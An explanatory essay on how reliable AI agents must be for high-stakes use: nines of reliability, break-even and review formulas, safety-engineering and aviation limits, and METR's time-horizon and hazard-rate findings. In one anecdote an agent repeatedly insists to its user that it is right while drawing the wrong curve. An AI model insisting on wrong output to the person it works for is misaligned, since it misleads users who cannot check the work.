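# How Reliable High-Stakes AI Must Be, and Whether Iteration Can Make Up for Unreliable Components

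## What the reliability question is

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job when someone depends on it. Builders of aircraft, reactors and cars have quantified it for decades. Reliability now also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task using software tools, for example to search the web, edit files, book a flight or issue a refund. Agents often succeed but sometimes fail, and the people who build and study them disagree about how much failure users can tolerate.

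On one view, consequential work needs a success rate (the share of attempts that give an acceptable result) of about 99.99 percent, and an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right is far from usable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar view in *New Paper*, an article announcing their measurements of AI agents. They judge, without deriving the range, that agents acting on their own in high-stakes settings need a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before unreliability stops being a worry, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to get there. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, one of its researchers sets a lower bar of 98 percent or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

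The opposing view starts from the fact that firms get dependable results from fallible people by checking and fixing their work. *self driving car bets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to programming. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, and a few rare moments matter more than all the easy ones. Software engineers write tests, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements that they can't check. If most work resembles programming more than driving, a tool that succeeds 80 or 90 percent of the time may be good enough for much of it.

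Some people who ask for many nines accept much of this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In their judgement, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

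### Nines

Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.99 percent is four. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, which makes 80 percent about 0.7 of a nine. The scale is useful because success rates that look close as percentages can have very different failure rates. Going from 99 to 99.99 percent adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures by a factor of 100.

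| Success rate per task | Nines | Expected failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 98% | 1.7 | 200 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

Going from 90 to 99.99 percent looks like a gain of ten points. It means cutting a thousand failures to one.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described that project on the Dwarkesh Podcast as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same of AI agents, so they distrust a straight-line projection of their own reliability scores, which would put agents at 100 percent in three years.

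### Per what?

A success rate is clear only if it specifies what is being counted, such as steps or whole tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right, and a task takes 100 steps, all of which have to be right. If the steps fail independently and nobody corrects them, the agent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its tasks, or about 37 percent. Calling it "99 percent reliable" without saying that the figure is per step would therefore be badly misleading. To complete 99.99 percent of its tasks, the agent could get only about one step in a million wrong.

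For a machine that runs continuously, a rate per hour makes more sense. The aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For a device that mostly waits, such as the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, engineers use a rate per demand, which is the share of needed shutdowns that the system carries out. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) uses another unit for AI agents, the failure rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task.

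Converting between units requires an assumption about how much the system is used, and it's easy to make one without noticing. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, put human driving mistakes at one every 400,000 miles "or every seven years". Those figures match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, several times what most motorists drive. The assumption matters even more for software, because many copies of a program can run at once. A coding agent that made one grave mistake in seven years of a single programmer's work sounds very reliable, but 2,500 copies, each doing one programmer's work, would make about one a day.

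We also need to define what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. At 90 percent reliability per problem, we should expect about a hundred wrong answers, but someone can check each answer separately and redo the wrong ones. METR contrasts this with a long debugging job, which can't be split up as neatly because every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

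Even with the unit settled, a success rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues complain that standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) count a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. They use "reliability" more broadly than a success rate, to cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands small changes in its instructions or tools, recognises when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the damage when it fails. An agent can also reach the right answer but break something along the way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluators measure the whole course of a task as well as its final result.

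### The part and the whole

Component reliability is the success rate of one model call, one agent or one person working alone. System reliability is the success rate of the whole arrangement, including any retries, checks, votes and human review. A long chain of steps with no correction makes the system less reliable than its components, as in the 100-step example, but checking can make it more reliable than they are.

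A coding tool might produce 100 suggestions, 90 of them good. If the programmer using it catches and fixes nine of the ten bad ones, the tool and programmer together reach 99 percent, although the tool itself is no more reliable. By this simple arithmetic, a second reviewer of the same quality would raise the figure to 99.9 percent, provided that reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same mistakes as the first.

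Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from comparing a figure for the whole system with a figure for one component. The demand for 99.99 percent reliability applies to what finally reaches the world, while the tolerance for 80 or 90 percent applies to a tool that somebody is checking. The figures coincide only when an agent works alone, with no checks, so that the component is the whole system. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan have this case in mind when they ask for three to five nines. Where checks do exist, the dispute is about how good they are. To turn a 90 percent component into a 99.99 percent system, the checks can miss no more than one failure in a thousand. With an 80 percent component, they can miss no more than one in two thousand.

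It isn't always obvious where a component ends. A commenter on *improved visualizations of metr time horizons paper*, another LessWrong post, thinks that neither people nor AI systems aim for very high reliability by default. To find out how reliable human experts can be, the commenter would tell them to keep testing until they are very confident that the task is done. An expert who does that is already a small system that includes a checker, so it would be unfair to compare their success rate with that of a model's first draft.

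### Two kinds of 80 percent

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task can report two different numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on each of three independent attempts, it has a 99.2 percent chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) but only a 51.2 percent chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3).

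The right measure depends on the user. A mathematician who needs one valid proof, and will recognise it, cares about pass@k. The manager of a customer-service desk cares about pass^k, because every caller with the same request should get the correct refund. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark τ-bench simulates such a desk.

Both formulas assume that every task has the same chance of success, but an average of 80 percent doesn't guarantee that. It could mean that every task succeeds four times in five, or that four tasks in five always succeed and the fifth never does. A test that runs each task once and reports the average doesn't show which is the case.

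| | Every task succeeds four times in five | Four tasks in five always succeed, the fifth never |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| Pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row applies a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. They run each task several times, take its success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. So the agent in the right-hand column scores 1 for consistency even though it always fails the same fifth of its tasks.

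Retrying helps in the first case but not in the second, where the agent fails the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt. However, the second agent's users can learn which tasks not to give it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, makes this point in an interview transcribed as The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, where she says that people who use these models in practice choose tasks that they expect to succeed. Real agents presumably mix the two patterns, and METR describes the results on its own tasks as "somewhere in between".

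### Where "80 to 90 percent" comes from

The lower figure has weaker support than the higher one. It is a rule of thumb for tools that people find tolerable when they work by repeated trial and correction, and the sources where it appears show that it is not a measured constant.

In the same interview the host, Tim Scarfe, objected that METR's headline numbers are based on a 50 percent success rate, which seemed to him nowhere near enough to replace software engineers. He imagined it would have to be "more like 80% or 90%". David Rein, a METR researcher, replied that he wasn't sure what the right level was. He said one could even argue for tracking a 10 percent success rate, because an AI company whose model succeeds that often has enough successes to train on and can raise the rate from there.

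METR reports a model's time horizon at success rates of both 50 and 80 percent. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at the stated rate. In the METR note, one of the method's main authors calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check", so it should not be read as a threshold of usefulness. Karpathy mentions 90 percent as the level of a demonstration that has yet to become a product. How much failure a tool's users will tolerate depends on how much effort it takes to check its work and how much harm a missed failure does.

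### Iteration and its limit

Iteration means producing a result, getting feedback on it, and revising or retrying before the result takes effect. The feedback may come from a test suite, another model, a colleague or the customer who reads the draft. Correcting the result before it takes effect is the hardest part to meet, because some actions are irreversible and do their harm before anyone can correct them.

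In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan uses a closely related distinction, between errors with minor consequences and errors with serious ones, to explain why some agents became popular sooner than others. He compares OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, with an agent that shops on the web. A reader can throw away a bad report, whereas a mistake by the shopping agent can waste money.

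Programming, the usual example of forgiving work, is forgiving before release, when programmers can test and rewrite the code as often as necessary. After release, some mistakes do harm that no patch can undo. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that production software is more like driving than people assume, since a single mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

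To make the case for iteration, Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that was reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but slow and expensive because it had to triple-check everything. He said such an agent would be "super convincing", as he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But when they spoke in 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve the reliability problem without further innovation.

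## When an application needs 99.99 percent, and when less is enough

The success rate a task needs depends on how much a success is worth and how much a failure costs. Suppose an agent acts with nobody checking its work. Each success brings a gain B, each failure causes a loss L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The average value of letting it act is then

pB − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if

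p > L / (B + L).

If an agent that issues refunds saves $5 of a clerk's work each time it gets one right, and each mistake costs the firm $45, the agent breaks even at 90 percent accuracy. The break-even rate reaches 99.99 percent only when a mistake costs $49,995, which is 9,999 times the gain.

| Break-even success rate per task | Loss from a failure, as a multiple of the gain | Loss if the gain is $5 |
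|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $5 |
| 80% | 4 | $20 |
| 90% | 9 | $45 |
| 98% | 49 | $245 |
| 99% | 99 | $495 |
| 99.9% | 999 | $4,995 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | $49,995 |

Summarising an email comes nowhere near the bottom row. Sending the deposit on a house to the right account easily could.

L is an average over all failures, so harmless failures lower it. Suppose one failure in a thousand causes a loss of 9,999 times the gain and the other 999 cause no loss. The average loss is about ten times the gain, and the break-even rate is 91 percent. An agent that often fails in harmless ways can still be worth using if its dangerous failures are rare enough.

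The formula is too lenient for some work. If a single failure would bankrupt a firm, the firm can't average that loss against thousands of small gains. The formula also assumes that whoever collects the gains pays for the losses. If a company saves $5 per task while its customers bear the $50,000 mistakes, it has little financial reason to aim for 99.99 percent. That is one argument for having regulators set the required reliability.

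### What a review changes

Now suppose someone reviews each result before it takes effect. The review costs c per task and catches a share d of the failures, which then do no harm. The average value becomes

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

Suppose a success earns the firm B = 1, a failure loses it L = 1,000, and the AI succeeds with probability p = 0.9. Without a review, the firm loses 99.1 per task on average, because a tenth of the attempts fail. With a review that costs 0.1 per task and catches 99.9 percent of failures, it gains 0.7 per task. The firm breaks even if the review catches 99.2 percent of failures, and loses 0.2 per task if it catches 99 percent.

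We can also ask how reliable the agent has to be, given the review. It breaks even when

p = [(1 − d)L + c] / [B + (1 − d)L].

In this example, the review lowers the agent's break-even rate from 99.9 percent to 55 percent.

In the METR note, Thomas Kwa sets a 98 percent bar for critical tasks that are hard to verify. He doesn't derive the figure, but by the same calculation, 98 percent is the break-even rate when a failure loses 49 times what a success gains. If a reviewer could catch nine failures in ten, at a cost of a tenth of the gain, the break-even rate for the same task would drop to 85 percent. Whether somebody can check the result therefore matters a great deal, even when the stakes are moderate.

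The formula leaves out the labour of redoing work that the reviewer rejects, including good work rejected by mistake. According to Kwa, an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. Subtler failures may also be harder to spot. So we can't assume that c and d stay the same as the agent improves, and a catch rate of 99.9 percent would be hard for any reviewer to achieve.

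The catch rate also depends on who reviews the output. In *It's time to be right* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes asking an agent to draw a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much fatter tails. The agent took five tries. It first drew a normal distribution, and it kept insisting that Brooker was wrong. He could keep sending the drawings back because he knew what the curve should look like, but someone who didn't know might have used the first one.

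### Limits for safety equipment

Engineers who build protective equipment work with explicit limits. The international standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants and automatic train stops, is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* sets them out as follows. The per-demand columns apply to functions that operate at most once a year, and the last column applies to functions in more frequent or continuous use.

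| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Success rate per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A success rate of 99.99 percent per demand is the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Rabanser and colleagues give a stricter figure for level 4, a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but Rausand's table puts that figure at the strictest end of the level 4 band. Level 1 starts just above 90 percent, so the standard covers even a safety function that fails almost one time in ten.

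Such a function can be useful because it is rarely the only protection. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats dangerously once in ten years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. If an automatic shutdown is the only safeguard, it can fail on no more than one overheating in 5,000, which puts it in level 3. If a pressure relief valve also prevents the explosion 99 times in 100, independently of the shutdown, the shutdown can fail one time in 50, and level 1 is enough. Rausand adds that designers can treat two protections as independent only if they can show that no common cause could disable both.

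The required level applies to the whole function. An emergency shutdown needs a sensor to detect overheating, a computer to decide what to do and a valve to carry it out. If engineers replaced the computer with an AI model, the model would have to be more reliable than the target for the whole shutdown, because sensors and valves fail too. A backup could relax that requirement. The standard encourages backups by letting designers claim at most level 3 for complex equipment without one, and less if many of the equipment's failures are both dangerous and undetected.

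How often a system is used also matters a great deal. A shutdown system that faces one emergency a year and works 99.99 percent of the time fails about once in 10,000 years. An agent with the same success rate that handles 10,000 requests a day fails about once a day. For functions in frequent use, the standard therefore limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 3 requires fewer than one in 10 million hours. An agent that took one safety-critical action every minute would have to make a dangerous error in fewer than one in 600 million actions.

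These limits count only dangerous failures, so they exclude safe ones, such as shutting down a healthy plant. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel, who builds AI systems for businesses, suggests a similar measure: the share of workflows that end in either success or an explicit handover to a person. By that measure, an agent that completes only 90 percent of its tasks could still reach 99.99 percent if it recognised nearly all of its failures and handed those tasks over.

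### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, the acceptable failure rate depends on how severe the failure is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying airliners, allows failures that cause some physical discomfort about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for failures that cause physical distress and possibly injuries, once in 10 million for those that seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in a billion for catastrophic failures, which kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

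The last figure applies separately to each way in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, so it is not a limit on crashes overall. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it came from an objective that all systems together should cause fewer than one accident in every 10 million flight hours. They had been causing about four, if they accounted for a tenth of all accidents.

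According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde then found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every catastrophe. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours. The FAA still uses this number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it says the number is not an accident-rate goal. Regulators arrived at it by trying to improve on past accident rates, without estimating B or L.

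A success rate of 99.99 percent per flight would be intolerable, because it would allow one catastrophe in 10,000 flights. An airline with 100 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would lose one about every 20 days. By comparison, if system failures caused one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, and each flight lasted two hours, they would destroy one aircraft every 5 million flights, a rate 500 times lower.

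No individual part has to meet the reliability target for the whole system. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophe. Its failure is catastrophic only if a second part has already failed unnoticed. The second part fails about once in a million hours, and the fault can stay hidden for ten hours. The probability that the first part fails during two and a half hours of use is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the probability that the second has a hidden fault is 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

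The FAA goes further and, with narrow exceptions, forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however rare that failure is. An AI system whose errors alone could bring down an aircraft would therefore be unacceptable at almost any measured success rate.

### The EU's AI Act

The accuracy rule in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no number. The rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain AI used in hiring, in credit decisions and in the safety components of regulated products. Developers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

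*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to complying with the Act, notes that the law doesn't clearly define these terms. A single threshold would make little sense for such a broad category, because a system that ranks job applicants and one that controls machinery can do very different kinds of harm. The Act instead directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

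Article 15 does require developers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. This gives the customer something like p in the break-even formula, but the customer still has to work out B and L. The article also doesn't specify a unit, so a developer could declare accuracy per step when the customer needs the success rate per task. As the 100-step example showed, the two can differ greatly.

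### Comparing agents with people

The break-even formula compares using an agent with leaving the task undone. Often, though, a person already does the job. If that person succeeds with probability h and costs w per task, and the agent costs next to nothing to run, the agent is the better choice when

p > h − w / (B + L).

When failures do little damage, saving the wage can make up for an agent's lower reliability, but in high-stakes work the agent has to be almost as reliable as the person it replaces. With B = 1, L = 4 and w = 0.5, an agent that replaces a person who succeeds 99 percent of the time needs to succeed only 89 percent of the time. But if L is 1,000 and the person succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, the agent needs to succeed at least 99.94 percent of the time.

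Human error rates are hard to estimate precisely. Nuclear regulators estimate them using human reliability analysis, to assess the risk that operators add to a plant. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty methods for this analysis in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They write that many of the established methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

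Xing and colleagues' system estimates human error rates for particular situations. The analyst starts with a base probability of error, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is, then adjusts it for conditions such as noise, interruptions, fatigue and time pressure. Xing and colleagues also collect data on how one human action affects the next and how people recover from their errors. An experienced operator following a familiar procedure may be much more reliable than the same operator in an unfamiliar emergency, so anyone who claims that an agent is "as reliable as a human" needs to specify the conditions.

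Driving gives a rough idea of how reliably people perform a task they have practised for years. Patel's figure of one mistake every 400,000 miles would mean one in every 40,000 ten-mile trips, or a success rate of 99.9975 percent per trip. He gave no source for it and didn't define "mistake". He presumably meant something like a crash, since drivers drift or brake late far more often than that and usually correct themselves in time. If so, the figure measures how reliable drivers are after they have corrected most of their own errors.

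### How many nines are worth paying for

More reliability is always welcome, but Karpathy's "march of nines" implies that each additional nine takes roughly the same amount of work. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there. After a flawless demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014, he thought the technology was nearly ready, but in 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished.

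Each further nine costs the same as the one before but avoids only a tenth as much loss, because cutting the failure rate from q to q/10 over N tasks avoids losses of 0.9qNL. Suppose a developer starts at 90 percent, expects a million tasks and pays $1 million for each further nine.

| Loss per failure | Success rate at which to stop | Losses the next nine would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | $900,000 |
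| $1,000 | 99.9% | $900,000 |
| $100,000 | 99.999% | $900,000 |

A 100-fold increase in the damage from each failure justifies two more nines of reliability, and so does a 100-fold increase in the number of tasks. A widely used agent should therefore be more reliable than a rarely used one that does the same work.

The idea that each additional nine takes the same amount of work is only Karpathy's impression from one project, and he wasn't sure how many nines the team had achieved. He also believes that remote staff help driverless cars more than passengers might expect, in which case people account for some of the cars' apparent reliability. He applies the argument only where failure has serious consequences. He says this excludes many jobs and industries, as well as much "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software and hardly look at the code.

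Mungel applies the march of nines to ordinary business software, where the case for it is weaker. He considers a ten-step workflow that runs ten times a day. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, it fails about every ten days, which he thinks still feels unreliable. At 99.99 percent, it fails about every three months, which he says starts to feel dependable. The whole workflow then succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a rate the break-even formula would require only if a failure lost 999 times what a success gains. The loss is seldom that large, because someone notices the interruption and can restart the workflow. Mungel's threshold is better understood as a judgement about how much interruption business users will tolerate.

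Brooker hypothesises that defects will limit the market for agents more than lack of capability will. He sorts uses by how often defects reach the user and how serious they are. If defects are frequent and serious, almost nobody will use the agent. If they are frequent but minor, people will still use it to summarise emails or write one-off scripts. If they are rare but serious, its users will mostly be experts who can review and debug its output. Everyone can use it only if defects are both rare and minor.

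Brooker gives no adoption figures to support this, and AWS sells several of the tools he goes on to describe for making agents more correct. It's also hard to separate defects from capability, since a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes on the same task. He acknowledges that his grid combines the difficulty of a problem with the agent's ability to solve it. Still, his view allows for mediocre components to be good enough, because he counts only the defects that users experience after the agent has had a chance to find and fix its own mistakes. He also thinks agents are very good at working around the gaps in the underlying models.

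Placing an agent on Brooker's grid requires knowing how serious its failures are as well as how common, so he, like Rabanser and colleagues, wants benchmarks that record more than a pass or a fail. He is also wary of pass@10, because when one attempt succeeds, the other nine may be wrong in important ways that nobody notices.

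## What current AI systems achieve, and how success falls with task length

If an agent gets each step of a task right 90 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) of ten-step tasks. Longer tasks need far more reliable steps to succeed as often.

| Success rate per step | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed |
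|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of steps lowers task reliability by about one nine, so 99.99 percent success on 100-step tasks requires about six nines (99.9999 percent) of reliability per step.

This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it noticed and fixed nine in ten of its wrong steps before they did any damage, its effective success rate per step would rise from 90 to 99 percent, and it would complete about 90 percent of its ten-step tasks. The calculation also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that errors are independent. The same number of errors ruins fewer tasks when they cluster, as when an agent misreads its instructions and gets all ten steps of one task wrong instead of making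 one error in each of ten tasks.

### METR's time horizons

To find out how real agents cope with longer tasks, METR tests them on about 230 tasks that would take a skilled person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR times most of them by paying professionals to do them, and researchers estimate the rest. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

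success rate = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵝ].

Here t is the task length, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80 percent.

The table gives METR's figures for three of Anthropic's Claude models. METR enlarged its set of tasks after measuring the first model, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

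| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 19% or less |

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Figures below that limit are also rough. In a March 2026 post on its statistical methods, METR says the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the results depend heavily on which tasks are in the set. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven.

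Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR recalculated the horizons of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve slope gently, which lengthened the 50 percent horizon because METR has few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

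A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed, so the horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace somebody for two working days. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task in its tests might take an experienced employee much less. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when the work is messier or when someone judges the whole result. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

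### A half-life for agents

Compounding offers a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. This risk is the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of T₅₀ completes a task of length t with probability

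S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Ord calls T₅₀ the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The total length determines the risk, so an hour's work has the same success rate whether we treat it as six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

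The formula also shows how much shorter tasks must be for higher success rates. The horizon at success rate p is T₅₀ × log₂(1/p), so the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured 80 percent horizon was a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

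He saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. But he noticed that the formula didn't fit people. The professionals METR hired completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 6 percent of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

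People may be better at catching and correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggested another explanation, that METR had combined the results of people with different abilities. Suppose half of a group fail at a rate of 50 percent an hour and the other half at 10 percent an hour. In the first hour, 30 percent of the group fail. In the second, only 24 percent of the remainder do, because half of the weaker members have already failed. The group's hazard rate falls although nobody has become more reliable. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, so it could also distort the results for a single AI model.

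### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton then tested whether the hazard rate really was constant. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall as the task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ).

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula. The hazard rate rises with length if k is above 1, much as the risk of death rises with age, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

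Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

With k at 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40 percent of what it was after one hour, and with k at 0.37 it is about 23 percent. The next table compares the three curves for agents or people with the same 50 percent horizon.

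| Length of the task | Constant hazard rate | k = 0.6 (AI models) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times T₅₀ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So Ord's original formula was too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. Very high reliability is therefore harder to reach than the formula predicted, because it is possible only on tasks much shorter than T₅₀.

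The human column may understate how well people can do on short tasks, because METR asked the people it timed to finish as quickly as possible, and they may have skipped checks that they would normally make. A falling hazard rate also may not mean that agents recover from their mistakes. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so Hamilton inferred the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, without seeing when each attempt went wrong. The hazard rate could be constant within each task and still appear to fall across tasks because some are easier than others.

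Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be close to the human value, because the model had an excellent 50 percent horizon but only an average 80 percent horizon. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was instead close to those for the other AI models. He suspects there is too little data on any one model to explain this.

The value of k hardly changed as models improved over the years. Newer models had a hazard rate that was lower by roughly the same factor at every point in a task, which lengthens the horizons for all success rates together. This agrees with METR's original finding that the 50 and 80 percent horizons both doubled about every seven months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

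If that's right, each further nine of reliability takes the same number of doublings. With a constant hazard rate, that number is 3.3, which takes just under two years at seven months per doubling. With k at 0.6, it is 5.5, which takes a little over three years. Faster doubling would shorten both periods. Karpathy's "march of nines" also assigns a constant amount to each nine, but he was describing the work each one took at Tesla, while METR measures only elapsed time.

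### The 99.99 percent horizon

The table shows the longest tasks a model could complete at higher success rates if its 50 percent horizon were exactly 16 hours, the lowest figure consistent with METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column uses METR's log-logistic curve, drawn through 16 hours at 50 percent and 3.1 hours at 80 percent.

| Required success rate per task | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
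|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 16 seconds |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 1 second |

At 80 percent, METR's 3.1 hours lies between the other two curves' predictions, which differ by a factor of about two. At 99.99 percent, those predictions differ by a factor of more than 300. None of the figures in the bottom row is a usable forecast. METR's shortest tasks take about a second, so 0.02 seconds is far shorter than anything it has tested.

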